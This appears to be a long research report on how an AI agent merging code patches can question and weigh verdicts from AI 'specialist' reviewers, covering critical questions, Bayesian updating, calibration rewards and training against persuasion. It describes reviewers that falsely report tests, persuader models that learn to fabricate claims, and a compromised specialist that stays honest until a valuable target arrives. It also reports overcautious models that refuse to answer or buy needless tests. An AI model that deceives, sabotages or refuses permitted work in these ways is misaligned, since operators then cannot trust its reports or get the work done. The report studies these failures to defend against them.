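For an agent, the biggest problem with this benchmark is its definition of a bad question. The guidelines class a question as invalid if it could apply to any text or if it introduces a concept the text doesn't mention. Both rules make sense for political debate, where they stop a model from repeating one stock phrase. But the first rule would reject "What did you check?" because it could be put to any reviewer about any patch, and an agent should ask that when the whole message is "the patch is safe". The second would reject "Has the code changed since your review?", which the agent needs to ask because the specialist never mentioned changes.

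The benchmark also doesn't test what a model does after asking its questions. Nobody in a 2016 debate will reply, so a question is marked on whether its answer could weaken the argument. An agent might write three excellent questions, get no answers, merge the patch anyway and still score 100%. The benchmark doesn't penalise needless questions about a sound argument either, because the model must always write three.

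The speakers are also people, mostly arguing about what ought to be done. An agent's claim that a test passed is narrower, and can often be checked against a log. Agents may therefore be easier to question well than politicians, but we can't confirm that from these scores.

### What a dataset of appeals to AI expertise would need

A better test would start from real messages sent by agents, including reviews, work reports, and summaries of other agents' reviews. Some should appeal to expertise openly and some only in passing, like "security review passed". Others should make no such appeal, so that a model can't pass by flagging every message. The designers would also have to decide whether a scanner's output counts as an appeal to expertise.

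Each message should be backed by a record of what the source did and whether the patch was safe. The designers could then plant one defect at a time, and an agent that asks could get the true answer.

| Critical question | Planted defect | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The specialist has been right on barely half of its past reviews | Its past verdicts and their outcomes |
| Field | It is reliable on memory errors, but this patch changes how passwords are stored | The same record, split by type of patch |
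| Opinion | It approved an earlier draft, and a lead agent reported this as "passed" | Its original message |
| Trustworthiness | It approved several earlier patches without opening the files | Logs of those reviews |
| Consistency | A second competent reviewer objected | The other review |
| Backup evidence | It reports a test that it never ran | The log of this review |

Each defect should appear with both safe and dangerous patches, to test whether an agent mistakes a bad review for proof of danger. Half the messages should have no defect, and the right response to these is to accept the claim after at most two questions.

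Because the outcomes are known, a question's usefulness need not be a matter of opinion. It can be the amount by which the answer reduces the expected cost of the agent's decision. Suppose 80% of patches are safe, merging a dangerous one costs 10 units and refusing a safe one costs 1. With no further information the agent should refuse, at an expected cost of 0.8, because merging would cost 2. Now suppose it asks whether the specialist ran the original attack on this build and saw it fail, and the true answer is yes for 90% of safe patches and 10% of dangerous ones. If the agent merges only on a yes, its expected cost is

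0.2 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

The question is worth 0.52 units. "Are you an expert?" is worth nothing if every specialist says yes. By this measure, a stock question scores well when its answer matters, and a new question isn't penalised for not being on a list. People would still have to judge whether two wordings amount to the same question, and the designers should publish how often these judges agree on each of the six questions.

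The number of cases follows from the precision required. To estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence and in the worst case, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

independent cases. Six defects would need about 580, and the same number of sound messages brings the total to roughly 1,150. EthiX has 81 appeals to expert opinion, none of which comes with a record of whether the expert was right.

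Finally, something has to answer the agent's questions, which the scripted user in the experiments by Basta and colleagues never did. A program could use the log to answer truthfully in some cases, and answer falsely or not at all in others. The score would depend on whether the agent then merged the right patches.

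## Training models to ask the questions and act on the answers

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model to ask Walton's six questions about claims from other AI systems. Searches turn up only related work, in which some researchers have put critical questions to models without training the models, and others have trained models to handle persuasion, authority or unreliable peers without using the questions.

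A developer who wants the patch-merging agent to question its specialist can add an instruction to the prompt, make the agent follow a fixed procedure, or train it. Adding an instruction takes the least work, but the evidence for it is poor. Basta and colleagues' instruction mostly made models more reluctant, and Pradhan and Goley's checklist also lowered the strongest models' trust in good evidence.

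*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason. In one condition, models rated each source's reliability before revising their answers. The size of their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with reference ratings of the same sources. So the models used their ratings to some extent, but those ratings were often wrong. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling good sources from bad.

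### Critical-Questions-of-Thought

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, built a fixed procedure around a model. Their questions come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim by way of a warrant, the reason why the data count in its favour. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model drafts a plan for solving the problem, divided into premises and conclusions, without giving an answer.
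2. It answers eight yes-or-no questions about the plan, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the logical steps are valid.
3. If at least seven answers are yes, the plan passes. Otherwise the model starts again. After five failed rounds the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the latest plan goes through regardless.
4. The model follows the plan and writes its answer.

In one test problem, oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas, and the model had to determine whether bananas cost more than both. Llama 3.1 70B answered no when it responded directly and yes when it used the procedure.

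Castagna and colleagues tested five models on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 10. Each cell gives the average marks for direct answers, ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the full procedure.

| Model | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.60 / 8.55 / 8.95 | 9.25 / 9.80 / 9.80 |
| GPT-4o | 8.30 / 8.20 / 8.45 | 9.50 / 8.95 / 9.60 |
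| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.45 / 8.25 / 8.90 | 8.75 / 8.85 / 9.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.05 / 7.50 / 8.40 | 8.95 / 9.35 / 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B | 6.75 / 7.70 / 7.30 | 8.75 / 8.55 / 9.15 |

The procedure won 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied one and lost one, but the margins are small. Castagna and colleagues also ran Llama and Nemotron with the plan but without the questions. Averaged over both models and both subjects, the plan alone raised the direct answer's score by 0.23 points, and adding the questions raised it by another 0.25. Over 20 test questions, that second gain totals 5 points, which could come from a single answer's score rising from 4 to 9. GPT-4o also judged the answers, although it was one of the models being compared.

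The procedure needs two changes before it would suit the patch-merging agent. First, it needs information from outside the model. The model questions its own plan and marks its own replies, and Castagna and colleagues never saw the procedure produce an answer that the model couldn't already have given. Second, the pass mark is too lenient for appeals to expertise. A specialist with good credentials and no evidence could pass five of Walton's six questions, yet in Carneades one failed assumption is enough to defeat the argument.

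Later work follows Walton more closely. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models give verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each argument, from a list that included expert opinion, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the case. The model that gave the verdict then answered the questions, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored its defence.

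Most models defended their arguments well. GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1% of cases, and every other model failed in at most 13%, except Sonnet 4.6 (55%) and Llama 3.3 (51%). Weak defences contained more hedging, but only 2.1% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answers, a good score shows skill at defending a position but is little evidence that the position is right. The scoring is also a bad basis for a training reward, because a specialist that admits "a variant of the attack might still work" could score lower than one that sounds certain, even though the agent needs to know about that risk.

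In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose that an AI system should write a structured record of the claim, the evidence, the tests and the verdict before making any lasting change. The record can include Walton's schemes and their questions. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether this design improves decisions.

### Training a model to resist and accept persuasion

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues changed the model itself. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions with known answers for up to four turns. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second usually copied the first. They then took turns as persuader and listener. The persuader wrote several replies, which argued from logic, appealed to emotion or tried to establish credibility. The listener wrote two replies, one when instructed to be accepting and one when instructed to resist.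 Each conversation therefore branched into a tree, which showed how it would have gone if a model had replied differently.

Every reply received a score:

score = (1 if the reply gives the right answer, otherwise 0) + the scores of all replies that follow from it.

Suppose the right answer is Shirley Bassey and the persuader argues for Paul McCartney. A listener's reply that sticks with Bassey and leads to two more right answers scores 3. A reply that gives in and leads to one right answer scores 1. The researchers paired these replies and kept only the pairs whose answers differed. In most pairs the better reply resisted the persuader, so they discarded some of those pairs to balance the set. They first trained the models to imitate the better replies, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

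In half of the test conversations, the model started with a right answer and faced an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it started with a wrong answer and faced an argument for the right one. Each cell shows accuracy before and after balanced training.

| Model | Keeping a right answer (%) | Accepting a correction (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25 → 53 | 66 → 59 | 45 → 56 |
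| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 → 62 | 59 → 60 | 43 → 61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 → 80 | 62 → 69 | 58 → 75 |

Only the largest model clearly improved in both directions, although its training conversations came from much smaller models. The others learned to resist with little or no loss of acceptance, which is still far better than training on resistance alone. The training also helped the 70B model in discussions with the untrained 8B model. Before training, the pair lost 82% of the 70B model's initial lead when it answered first; after training, they lost 18%.

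What these models learned matters more for the patch-merging agent than how much they improved. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of the trained Llama-3.1-8B's decisions about whether to switch answers from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare the two answers with its own knowledge and take the more plausible one. That works for trivia the model half remembers, but it doesn't help when an agent can't tell from reading the code whether a patch is safe, which is when it most needs a specialist.

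### Training with unreliable AI peers

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, trained models in simulated quizzes with AI peers. Rewarding right answers without constraining how the model reasoned gave the best overall results, ahead of prompting and of training on written-out answers. However, the peers' influence reduced the trained models' accuracy more than it reduced the original models' accuracy. The quiz also measured a peer's trustworthiness by how often the peer had agreed with the model, so a peer that shared the model's mistakes would score well.

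In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a real track record to learn from. In their first experiments, one peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other had always been wrong. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 86.5% on mathematics problems after training on right answers alone, with the peers' reasoning visible. But it had mostly ignored the record and judged the answers in front of it. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles in the final round, so that the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. When both peers were wrong, the model scored 48.7%, compared with 64.9% when trained and tested without peers.

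The researchers then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model saw only the past rounds and earned a reward for naming the reliable peer. In the second, it saw its own summary of the record and the new answers. With the peers' reasoning hidden, splitting the task raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% in coding. Using the same reward in a single stage lowered accuracy to 62.2% in mathematics and 55.4% in coding, because the model earned the reward by using clues in the current answers instead of studying the record. Any bonus for asking good questions about a specialist could go wrong in the same way.

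Trusting a peer because of its record is also risky. Larger models did better with the two-stage procedure even without training, but those tests always included a strong peer. When the trusted peer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%.

### Separating authority from evidence

The closest existing training set is from *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026). For each of 800 questions, they wrote one passage of evidence for an opinion and another against it. They paired each passage with an assertion of the opinion at each of three levels of authority, giving six versions of every question. The model should follow the evidence and ignore the authority.

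Their reward has five parts, because a single score can fail to distinguish a model that gives in to authority from one that ignores the evidence. Four parts reward the model for keeping the answer it gave without pressure, matching the evidence, taking a clear position when the evidence shifts to the other side, and being factually accurate. The fifth penalises hedging and empty agreement. Removing one part mainly damaged the behaviour it was meant to teach. Without the penalty, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's score for empty agreement rose from 0 to 0.29.

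The overall gains were modest. The share of answers that held steady under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. The figures should also be treated with some caution, because Mohsin and colleagues report a value of −0.78 for one partly trained model on a measure of how far answers differ under opposite evidence, but define that measure as an average of probabilities, which can't be negative.

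The trained models also followed suggested wrong answers 15 to 17 percentage points less often in a separate test that used wording absent from training. They did not improve where the right response was to challenge a premise, which is what critical questions are for. The reward compares each answer with the one the model gives without pressure, so it can't train a model that starts out wrong to accept a better-informed specialist's word.

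Other work suggests that related skills can be trained. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes a method that taught models to disregard mere repetition of a claim while keeping their preferences among sources, which is relevant to the consistency question. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state the hidden steps of arguments and found gains on seven critical-thinking tasks.

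### A proposed training set

The following design is a proposal that nobody has tested. It uses eight versions of the patch case. The specialist's message is always "the patch is safe", and three things vary independently:

- The patch closes the hole, or it leaves the hole open.
- The system prompt calls the source a security specialist, or only "another agent".
- If the agent asks what the source checked, the source supplies a test that the agent can run, or it says only that it read the code carefully.

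Each version is equally common, so only the result of the test predicts whether the patch is safe, not the label or the existence of a test. The agent can merge the patch, reject it or hold it for a human reviewer.

| Action | Patch is safe | Patch is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | +1 | −1 |
| Reject | −1 | +1 |
| Hold | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Asking the question lowers the reward by 0.05, and running the test lowers it by another 0.05. If the test is accurate and the agent can't judge the code by reading it, some simple habits earn the following average rewards.

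| Habit | Test available | No test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always merge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge for a "specialist", otherwise reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always hold | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ask, then merge whatever the reply | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Ask, follow the test if there is one, otherwise hold | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Constant trust and constant doubt both earn nothing, and asking without using the reply earns less than nothing.

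The eight versions need a mirrored set in which the source calls the patch dangerous, so that the agent doesn't learn a rule about the word "safe". They also need cases in which the operator supplies a real track record, because otherwise the agent might learn that no source ever deserves trust without a test. If a source's verdicts have been right 90% of the time on similar patches, following its verdict earns 0.8 on average, far more than holding. A test of the six critical questions would need planted defects, such as approval of an earlier draft, and these could also supply training cases for the other questions.

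The even split between safe and dangerous patches is artificial. If 90% of patches were safe, always merging would earn an average of 0.8 under these rewards, and the penalty for merging a dangerous patch would have to rise from 1 to 9 to bring the average back to zero. The designers could state the base rate in each prompt and vary it together with the penalty.

Training would start with written examples in which an agent asks, tests and acts on the result, because reward training can't reinforce asking in a model that never asks. Examples alone are unlikely to be enough. When Mohsin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on good answers given without pressure, its answers became less steady under pressure, and only the later reward training reversed the decline.

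### How the training could fail

The agent might ask its questions and ignore the answers. The reward above discourages this, but a developer who found learning slow might add a bonus for good questions, which the agent could earn without using the answers to decide whether to merge. Grading the agent's written reasoning isn't a safe substitute. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found that when models moved away from a biased answer internally, their written reasoning rarely showed the correction. A better test changes only the source's reply. In one version the source says it tested this build, and in the other it says, just as confidently, that it tested an earlier one. An agent that ignores the answers will make the same decision in both.

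A model can also easily learn by accident to be suspicious of everything. In an early version of the training by Mohsin and colleagues, the model began giving short, noncommittal answers. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B only to resist, some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all, and average accuracy fell from 73% to 44% before anyone challenged the model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balanced its training pairs across both directions of opinion to keep models from always disagreeing. The proposed set has a similar balance, but the agent could still become too suspicious. To check, testers could give it new patches that are nearly all safe and well supported, and count how many it rejects or holds. They would also need a set of mostly dangerous patches, since an agent that trusted everyone would pass the first test.

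If every training case uses the label "security specialist", the agent may learn only to ignore that phrase. It could then defer to a "verified scanner", much as the models that Kumar and Chopra tested deferred to a "verified source". The held-out tests should therefore use labels that never appeared in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) has three useful patterns, each in two wordings: a professor insists on an answer, a professor says that a named answer is wrong, and a speaker admits to being wrong almost every time. A new title with no evidence to support it shouldn't change the agent's decision. The professor's denial should count against the named answer, and the admission should lower the agent's trust. The tests should also include a title that the operator grants only to reviewers that pass an examination, to check that the agent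 hasn't learned to ignore every title.

The sources can learn too, which is a harder problem. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a receiver's beliefs. Against a stubborn receiver, Qwen3-8B's average effect on those beliefs rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one set of test games, the persuader went from making up about one claim per game to more than six. Persuaders trained against a stubborn receiver used false information almost every time, compared with 73% of the time for those trained against a neutral one. So a receiver that is merely harder to convince may lead persuaders to fabricate more. Persuasive skill can also carry over to new targets. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one receiver also became more persuasive to two others.

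A company that charges for each approval could end up training its reviewers this way. Researchers could test for the problem by freezing the trained agent, training new sources to get patches merged, and measuring how many dangerous patches get through. Some of the sources should supply rigged test scripts, so that the agent passes only if it runs the operator's own copy of the attack. When a claim has no such test, a persuasive source may still convince the agent.

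Finally, the agent may check too much. Castagna and colleagues' procedure could take minutes per answer, and an agent that questioned every message would slow down a large system. Under the proposed rewards, an agent that can partly judge the code should skip the question only if it is more than 92.5% sure of its own verdict. If the penalties for asking and testing were each five times as large, that threshold would fall to 62.5%. The agent therefore needs to know roughly how likely its verdict is to be right, which rewards for accurate confidence might teach. A held-out test could vary the penalty for checking and the harm a bad patch would do, and record how often the agent checks. The agent should check a change to the login code even when the penalty is high, and accept a spelling correction in a comment without asking.

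## Calibration: weighing a source by its probability of being right

An agent that asks a critical question still has to decide how much the answer should count. For that it needs a rough idea of how likely the specialist is to be right. Three different things go by the name of confidence here:

- The agent's confidence in its own answer. After reading the patch, it may think there is a 20% chance that the patch is safe.
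- The confidence that the source states. The specialist may write that it is "95% sure" the patch is safe.
- The agent's estimate of the source's reliability. It may think the specialist gets 90% of such verdicts right.

The stated figure is the easiest to fake, since any specialist can write "95%". If the specialist's earlier claims at 95% turned out right only 70% of the time, the agent should discount the number. A well-calibrated specialist's figures don't need that correction, but they can still be uninformative. A specialist that is right on 90% of patches and says "90% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent can't use that number to decide which verdicts to double-check.

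### Bayes' rule for testimony

Bayes' rule combines the agent's own confidence with its estimate of the specialist's reliability. Let p be the probability the agent gives to "the patch is safe" before it hears from the specialist. Let r be the probability that the specialist's verdict is right, whether the patch is safe or dangerous. After the specialist says "safe", the agent's probability should be

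p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)].

The numerator is the chance that the patch is safe and the specialist is right. The denominator adds the chance that the patch is dangerous and the specialist is wrong. If the agent starts out 20% sure the patch is safe and the specialist is right 90% of the time, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the specialist is right only 60% of the time, the result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%. To bring this agent past 50%, the specialist has to be right more than 80% of the time, because the agent starts out 80% sure the patch is dangerous. The rule also assumes that the specialist's mistakes are independent of the agent's.

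A single reliability figure can hide how informative a reviewer's approvals are. Suppose reviewer A approves 95% of safe patches and 60% of dangerous ones, while reviewer B approves 80% of safe patches and 5% of dangerous ones. If 90% of all patches are safe, A is right 89.5% of the time and B only 81.5%. But A also approves most dangerous patches, so if the agent thinks a patch has a 20% chance of being safe, A's approval raises that to just 28%, while B's raises it to 80%. An operator who chose the more accurate reviewer would get less informative approvals, though more informative rejections, since A rejects dangerous patches at eight times the rate of safe ones and B at less than five times. A useful record therefore gives separate error rates for safe and dangerous patches.

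### Putting the critical questions into a network

The agent is rarely sure how competent or how honest the specialist is. A Bayesian network can represent this uncertainty by linking several uncertain facts, each with a table of probabilities, so that evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a network for arguments that rely on an expert's word, with the expert's expertise and trustworthiness at its centre. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings broadly matched the network's predictions. These results are evidence about how people reason, so they bear only indirectly on how anyone should reason.

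A small example shows what such a network can add. Suppose the agent gives the specialist a 70% chance of being competent and, separately, a 90% chance of being honest. An honest specialist judges 90% of patches correctly if it is competent and 60% if it is not. A dishonest one calls every patch safe. The agent again starts at 20%, and the specialist says "safe".

| What the agent has established | Probability that the patch is safe |
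|---|---|
| Nothing further | 43% |
| The specialist is competent | 54% |
| The specialist is honest | 52% |
| Both | 69% |

The table assigns a value to the answers to two of Walton's questions. The network also works backwards, from the outcome to the specialist. If the patch later proves dangerous, the probability that the specialist is dishonest rises from 10% to 37%, and the probability that it is competent falls from 70% to 49%.

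In Carneades, untrustworthiness has no effect until someone produces evidence of it, but in the network, an unproven 10% chance of dishonesty lowers the agent's confidence from 69% to 54%. Supporters of the Bayesian approach argue that a burden of proof makes sense between two parties in a dispute, but not for someone thinking alone, who only wants to know what is true and has no opponent to bring the missing evidence. The patch-merging agent usually works alone, so the objection has some force here.

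Walton rejects the probabilistic reading and calls the scheme "defeasible but not inductive in nature". On this view, scientific knowledge is a set of commitments that scientists retract when new evidence comes in. But probabilities also fall with new evidence, so a conclusion being open to revision is no reason to avoid them. Walton also holds that the argument gets stronger as the arguer answers more of the questions, but he offers no way to calculate the increase, whereas the network does.

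A better objection is that nobody knows the right numbers. The usual reply is to vary them and see whether the decision changes. If the operator requires a 95% chance that a patch is safe before merging it, no row of the table is high enough, and it hardly matters whether the specialist's chance of being honest is 90% or 99%. The objection is also weaker for AI sources than for human experts, because an operator can run a specialist on old patches and count its mistakes.

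Someone also has to choose the network's variables. Pei and Chin (2022), in *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument*, complain that much of the work on judging expert opinion ignores research on what makes experts reliable, and they rebuild Walton's questions from that research. bnRep's *argument Bayesian Network* (2025), the documentation for a software copy of their network, lists variables that include regular practice, feedback, objective evidence, how the expert reaches decisions, and validity, meaning how predictable the field is. These variables would help explain the poor record of the political forecasters in Mizrahi's argument, who had plenty of practice in a field with few regularities. For an AI reviewer, the matching question is whether anyone has trained or tested it on patches with known outcomes, which is more useful than asking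 whether it is "credible". However, the list has no variable for trustworthiness, so the network would give a highly competent saboteur a good rating.

The agent needs both critical questions and probabilities here. Bayes' rule would not prompt it to ask whether the specialist reviewed an earlier draft, but the opinion question does. Once the agent knows that the draft was different, it can use the rule to update its estimate. If the specialist would have approved the old draft whether or not the new one is safe, the approval is not evidence that the new one is safe, and the agent goes back to 20%.

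### Models that guess, and a reward for admitting doubt

A specialist's verdict is better evidence if the specialist admits when it doesn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest, so about 80% of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses wrongly on only one and declines the other 29, so about 99% of its answers are right. An answer from the second model is therefore far better evidence, even though both models know the same amount.

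Training by reward can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing and nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its average reward is 0.49. If it claims to be certain, that falls to 0.40, and if it retreats to 50%, it gets 0.45. In general the best policy is to state the true probability p, which earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

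Forecasters often use a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest probabilities but has no upper limit. Under that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get 0, so the model would learn to be wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty such as the Brier score avoids this.

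The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary reward training and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with the ordinary reward and 62.1% with the new one. When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the model trained with the new reward gave the right answer more confidence about 69% of the time, while the model trained with the ordinary reward did no better than chance.

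The gains were smaller outside the training material. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after the new training. An average error of 21 percentage points is still large, so a specialist's calibration in one field may be a poor guide to its calibration in another. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

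Both methods teach a model how far to trust its own answers. This would help the patch-merging agent judge how reliable its own initial view is, and it would make the confidence reported by specialists trained the same way more useful. It wouldn't protect the agent from a specialist that deliberately misleads it, or teach the agent to estimate how reliable other sources are. A developer could try to teach that with the same reward, by asking the agent for the probability that the specialist's verdict is right and scoring the answer once the truth is known.

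### Helpful and malicious advisers

Robinson and colleagues built a procedure that keeps the agent's own ability and its trust in an adviser as two separate numbers. They tested it on the three tasks from the start of the report. In the web task, the agent followed links between pages copied from real sites, looking for a safe download of a video game, and failed if it landed on a virus or ran out of moves. In the shopping task, it chose among four real listings for the same kind of item, one of them a scam that the marketplace later removed. In the code task, it chose among four patches. In all three, the adviser sent a sentence or two of reasons before every decision.

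Without the procedure, a model's unaided success on a task did not reliably predict how well it did under misleading advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points on the code task, but its score on the web task fell from 75% to zero.

The procedure, which they call a vigilance harness, makes three separate requests to the model, so that the adviser's wording can't affect the judgement:

1. One request turns the advice into a plain action, such as "merge B".
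2. Another asks how good the result of that action would be, without showing the advice. The answer, v, runs from −1 (entirely against the goal) to 1 (ideal).
3. A third asks what the model would do with no adviser.

The harness then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of seeing such a rating if the adviser is benevolent, and (1 − v)/2 as the probability if the adviser is malicious. Bayes' rule gives

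P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)].

The estimate moves only part of the way towards P, and moves less when the rating is lukewarm:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ).

Finally, the harness compares λ with τ, the model's unaided success rate on the task. If the adviser and the model recommend different actions, the harness follows whichever has the higher number.

Suppose the patch-merging agent has a τ of 0.7 and the adviser recommends a different patch from the one it prefers. If the agent rates the result of the advised merge at −0.5, then P is 0.25 and λ falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.25), or about 0.44, so the agent keeps its own choice. If it rates the result at 0.9, P is 0.95 and λ rises to 0.7025, just enough for the agent to follow the advice. At a rating of 0.8, λ reaches only 0.66, so the agent rejects the advice even though it considers it very good.

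The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the six models.

| Task | No adviser | Misleading advice | Misleading, with harness | Helpful advice | Helpful, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web (4 problems) | 79.2 | 29.2 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Shopping (10) | 67.8 | 21.7 | 66.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
| Code (10) | 66.7 | 40.8 | 63.3 | 98.3 | 83.3 |
| All | 71.2 | 30.6 | 66.9 | 91.1 | 73.9 |

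On the code task, the harness recovered 22.5 points under misleading advice, whereas a prompt that only warned the model about manipulation recovered 0.8.

The equations explain much of the performance lost with the harness under helpful advice. A single message can't move λ below 0.25 or above 0.75, and the models' own success rates were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a new adviser had little chance of overruling them. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.2, the models had to follow any first message, and on the shopping and code tasks they solved nothing under misleading advice and everything under helpful advice. With τ at 0.8, they solved 67–70% of those tasks whatever the adviser said, much as if there had been no adviser.

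Whether the harness is worth using depends on how much of the advice is good. On the code task, the figures in the table imply that the harness beats both ignoring the adviser and simply listening to it when 17% to 60% of the advice is helpful. Averaged over all three tasks, the range is only 61% to 68%. These figures are rough because there were few problems, but they suggest that the agent would have done better alone, particularly on the web task. On that task, the models rated even the right next page only 0.05 on average, probably because all the pages looked dangerous.

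The harness has the advantage of needing no record of the adviser and no feedback about results, because λ depends entirely on the model's own ratings. Its main weakness is that it is only as good as those ratings. In a further test with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness did. The harness also discards the adviser's reasons, so if a specialist attaches a working attack on the agent's preferred patch, the harness keeps only the recommendation to "merge B". An agent that asked for evidence and ran the attack would learn much more.

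### A specialist with no record

A new specialist has no error rates to put into Bayes' rule, but the operator can start with the record of similar systems. If comparable reviewers are right 80% of the time, the operator can credit the new one with 8 correct verdicts out of an imaginary 10. If it then gives ten real verdicts and all are correct, the total becomes 18 out of 20, an estimate of 90%. If only five are correct, the estimate is 65%. The more alike the earlier reviewers were, the longer the imaginary record should be.

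The agent also has to decide how much to spend on finding out more. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests this with 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about imperfect partners. Depending on the scenario, the model can rely on a partner, test it, help it or do without it. The prompt gives all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time, and the other six models did so 81–93% of the time.

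Some models checked far too much. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing cost more than it was worth, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, including 61 for which no result could have improved the later decisions. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 units and reduced later losses by only 0.046.

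Models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a route. Booking both routes costs slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but a success then shows only that at least one adviser was right. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. Across the 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sol chose the informative option every time, Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Yet when the same kind of information came as a paid audit, Sonnet 5 bought it every time it was worth buying. The patch-merging agent could do the equivalent of relying on one adviser by giving a new specialist sole charge of some minor patches, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to trace.

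Better probabilities did not reliably lead to better decisions. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would calculate. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A model trained to estimate reliability accurately may therefore still need help acting on the estimate, such as a program that compares the expected costs. Sol seems not to need that help when the prompt states the costs, but operators seldom include them.

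### A specialist that behaves well until it matters

A track record is evidence only if a bad source would have produced a worse one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls the specialist and has it judge ordinary patches honestly until a valuable target comes along. After 200 correct verdicts on ordinary patches, the chance is still 1%, because an honest specialist and a compromised one are equally likely to produce that record.

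Now a change to the login code arrives. Without an attacker, 10% of such changes are dangerous, and an honest specialist is right about 90% of them. An attacker who controls the specialist has also written the change, so it is certain to be dangerous and to be approved. If sabotage were impossible, an approved change would have a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. The 1% chance of sabotage doubles that to 2.4%. If the agent has an accurate test, it should run it whenever a bad merge would cost more than about 41 times as much as the test, however long the specialist's record is. A bad merge to a login system will nearly always cost that much.

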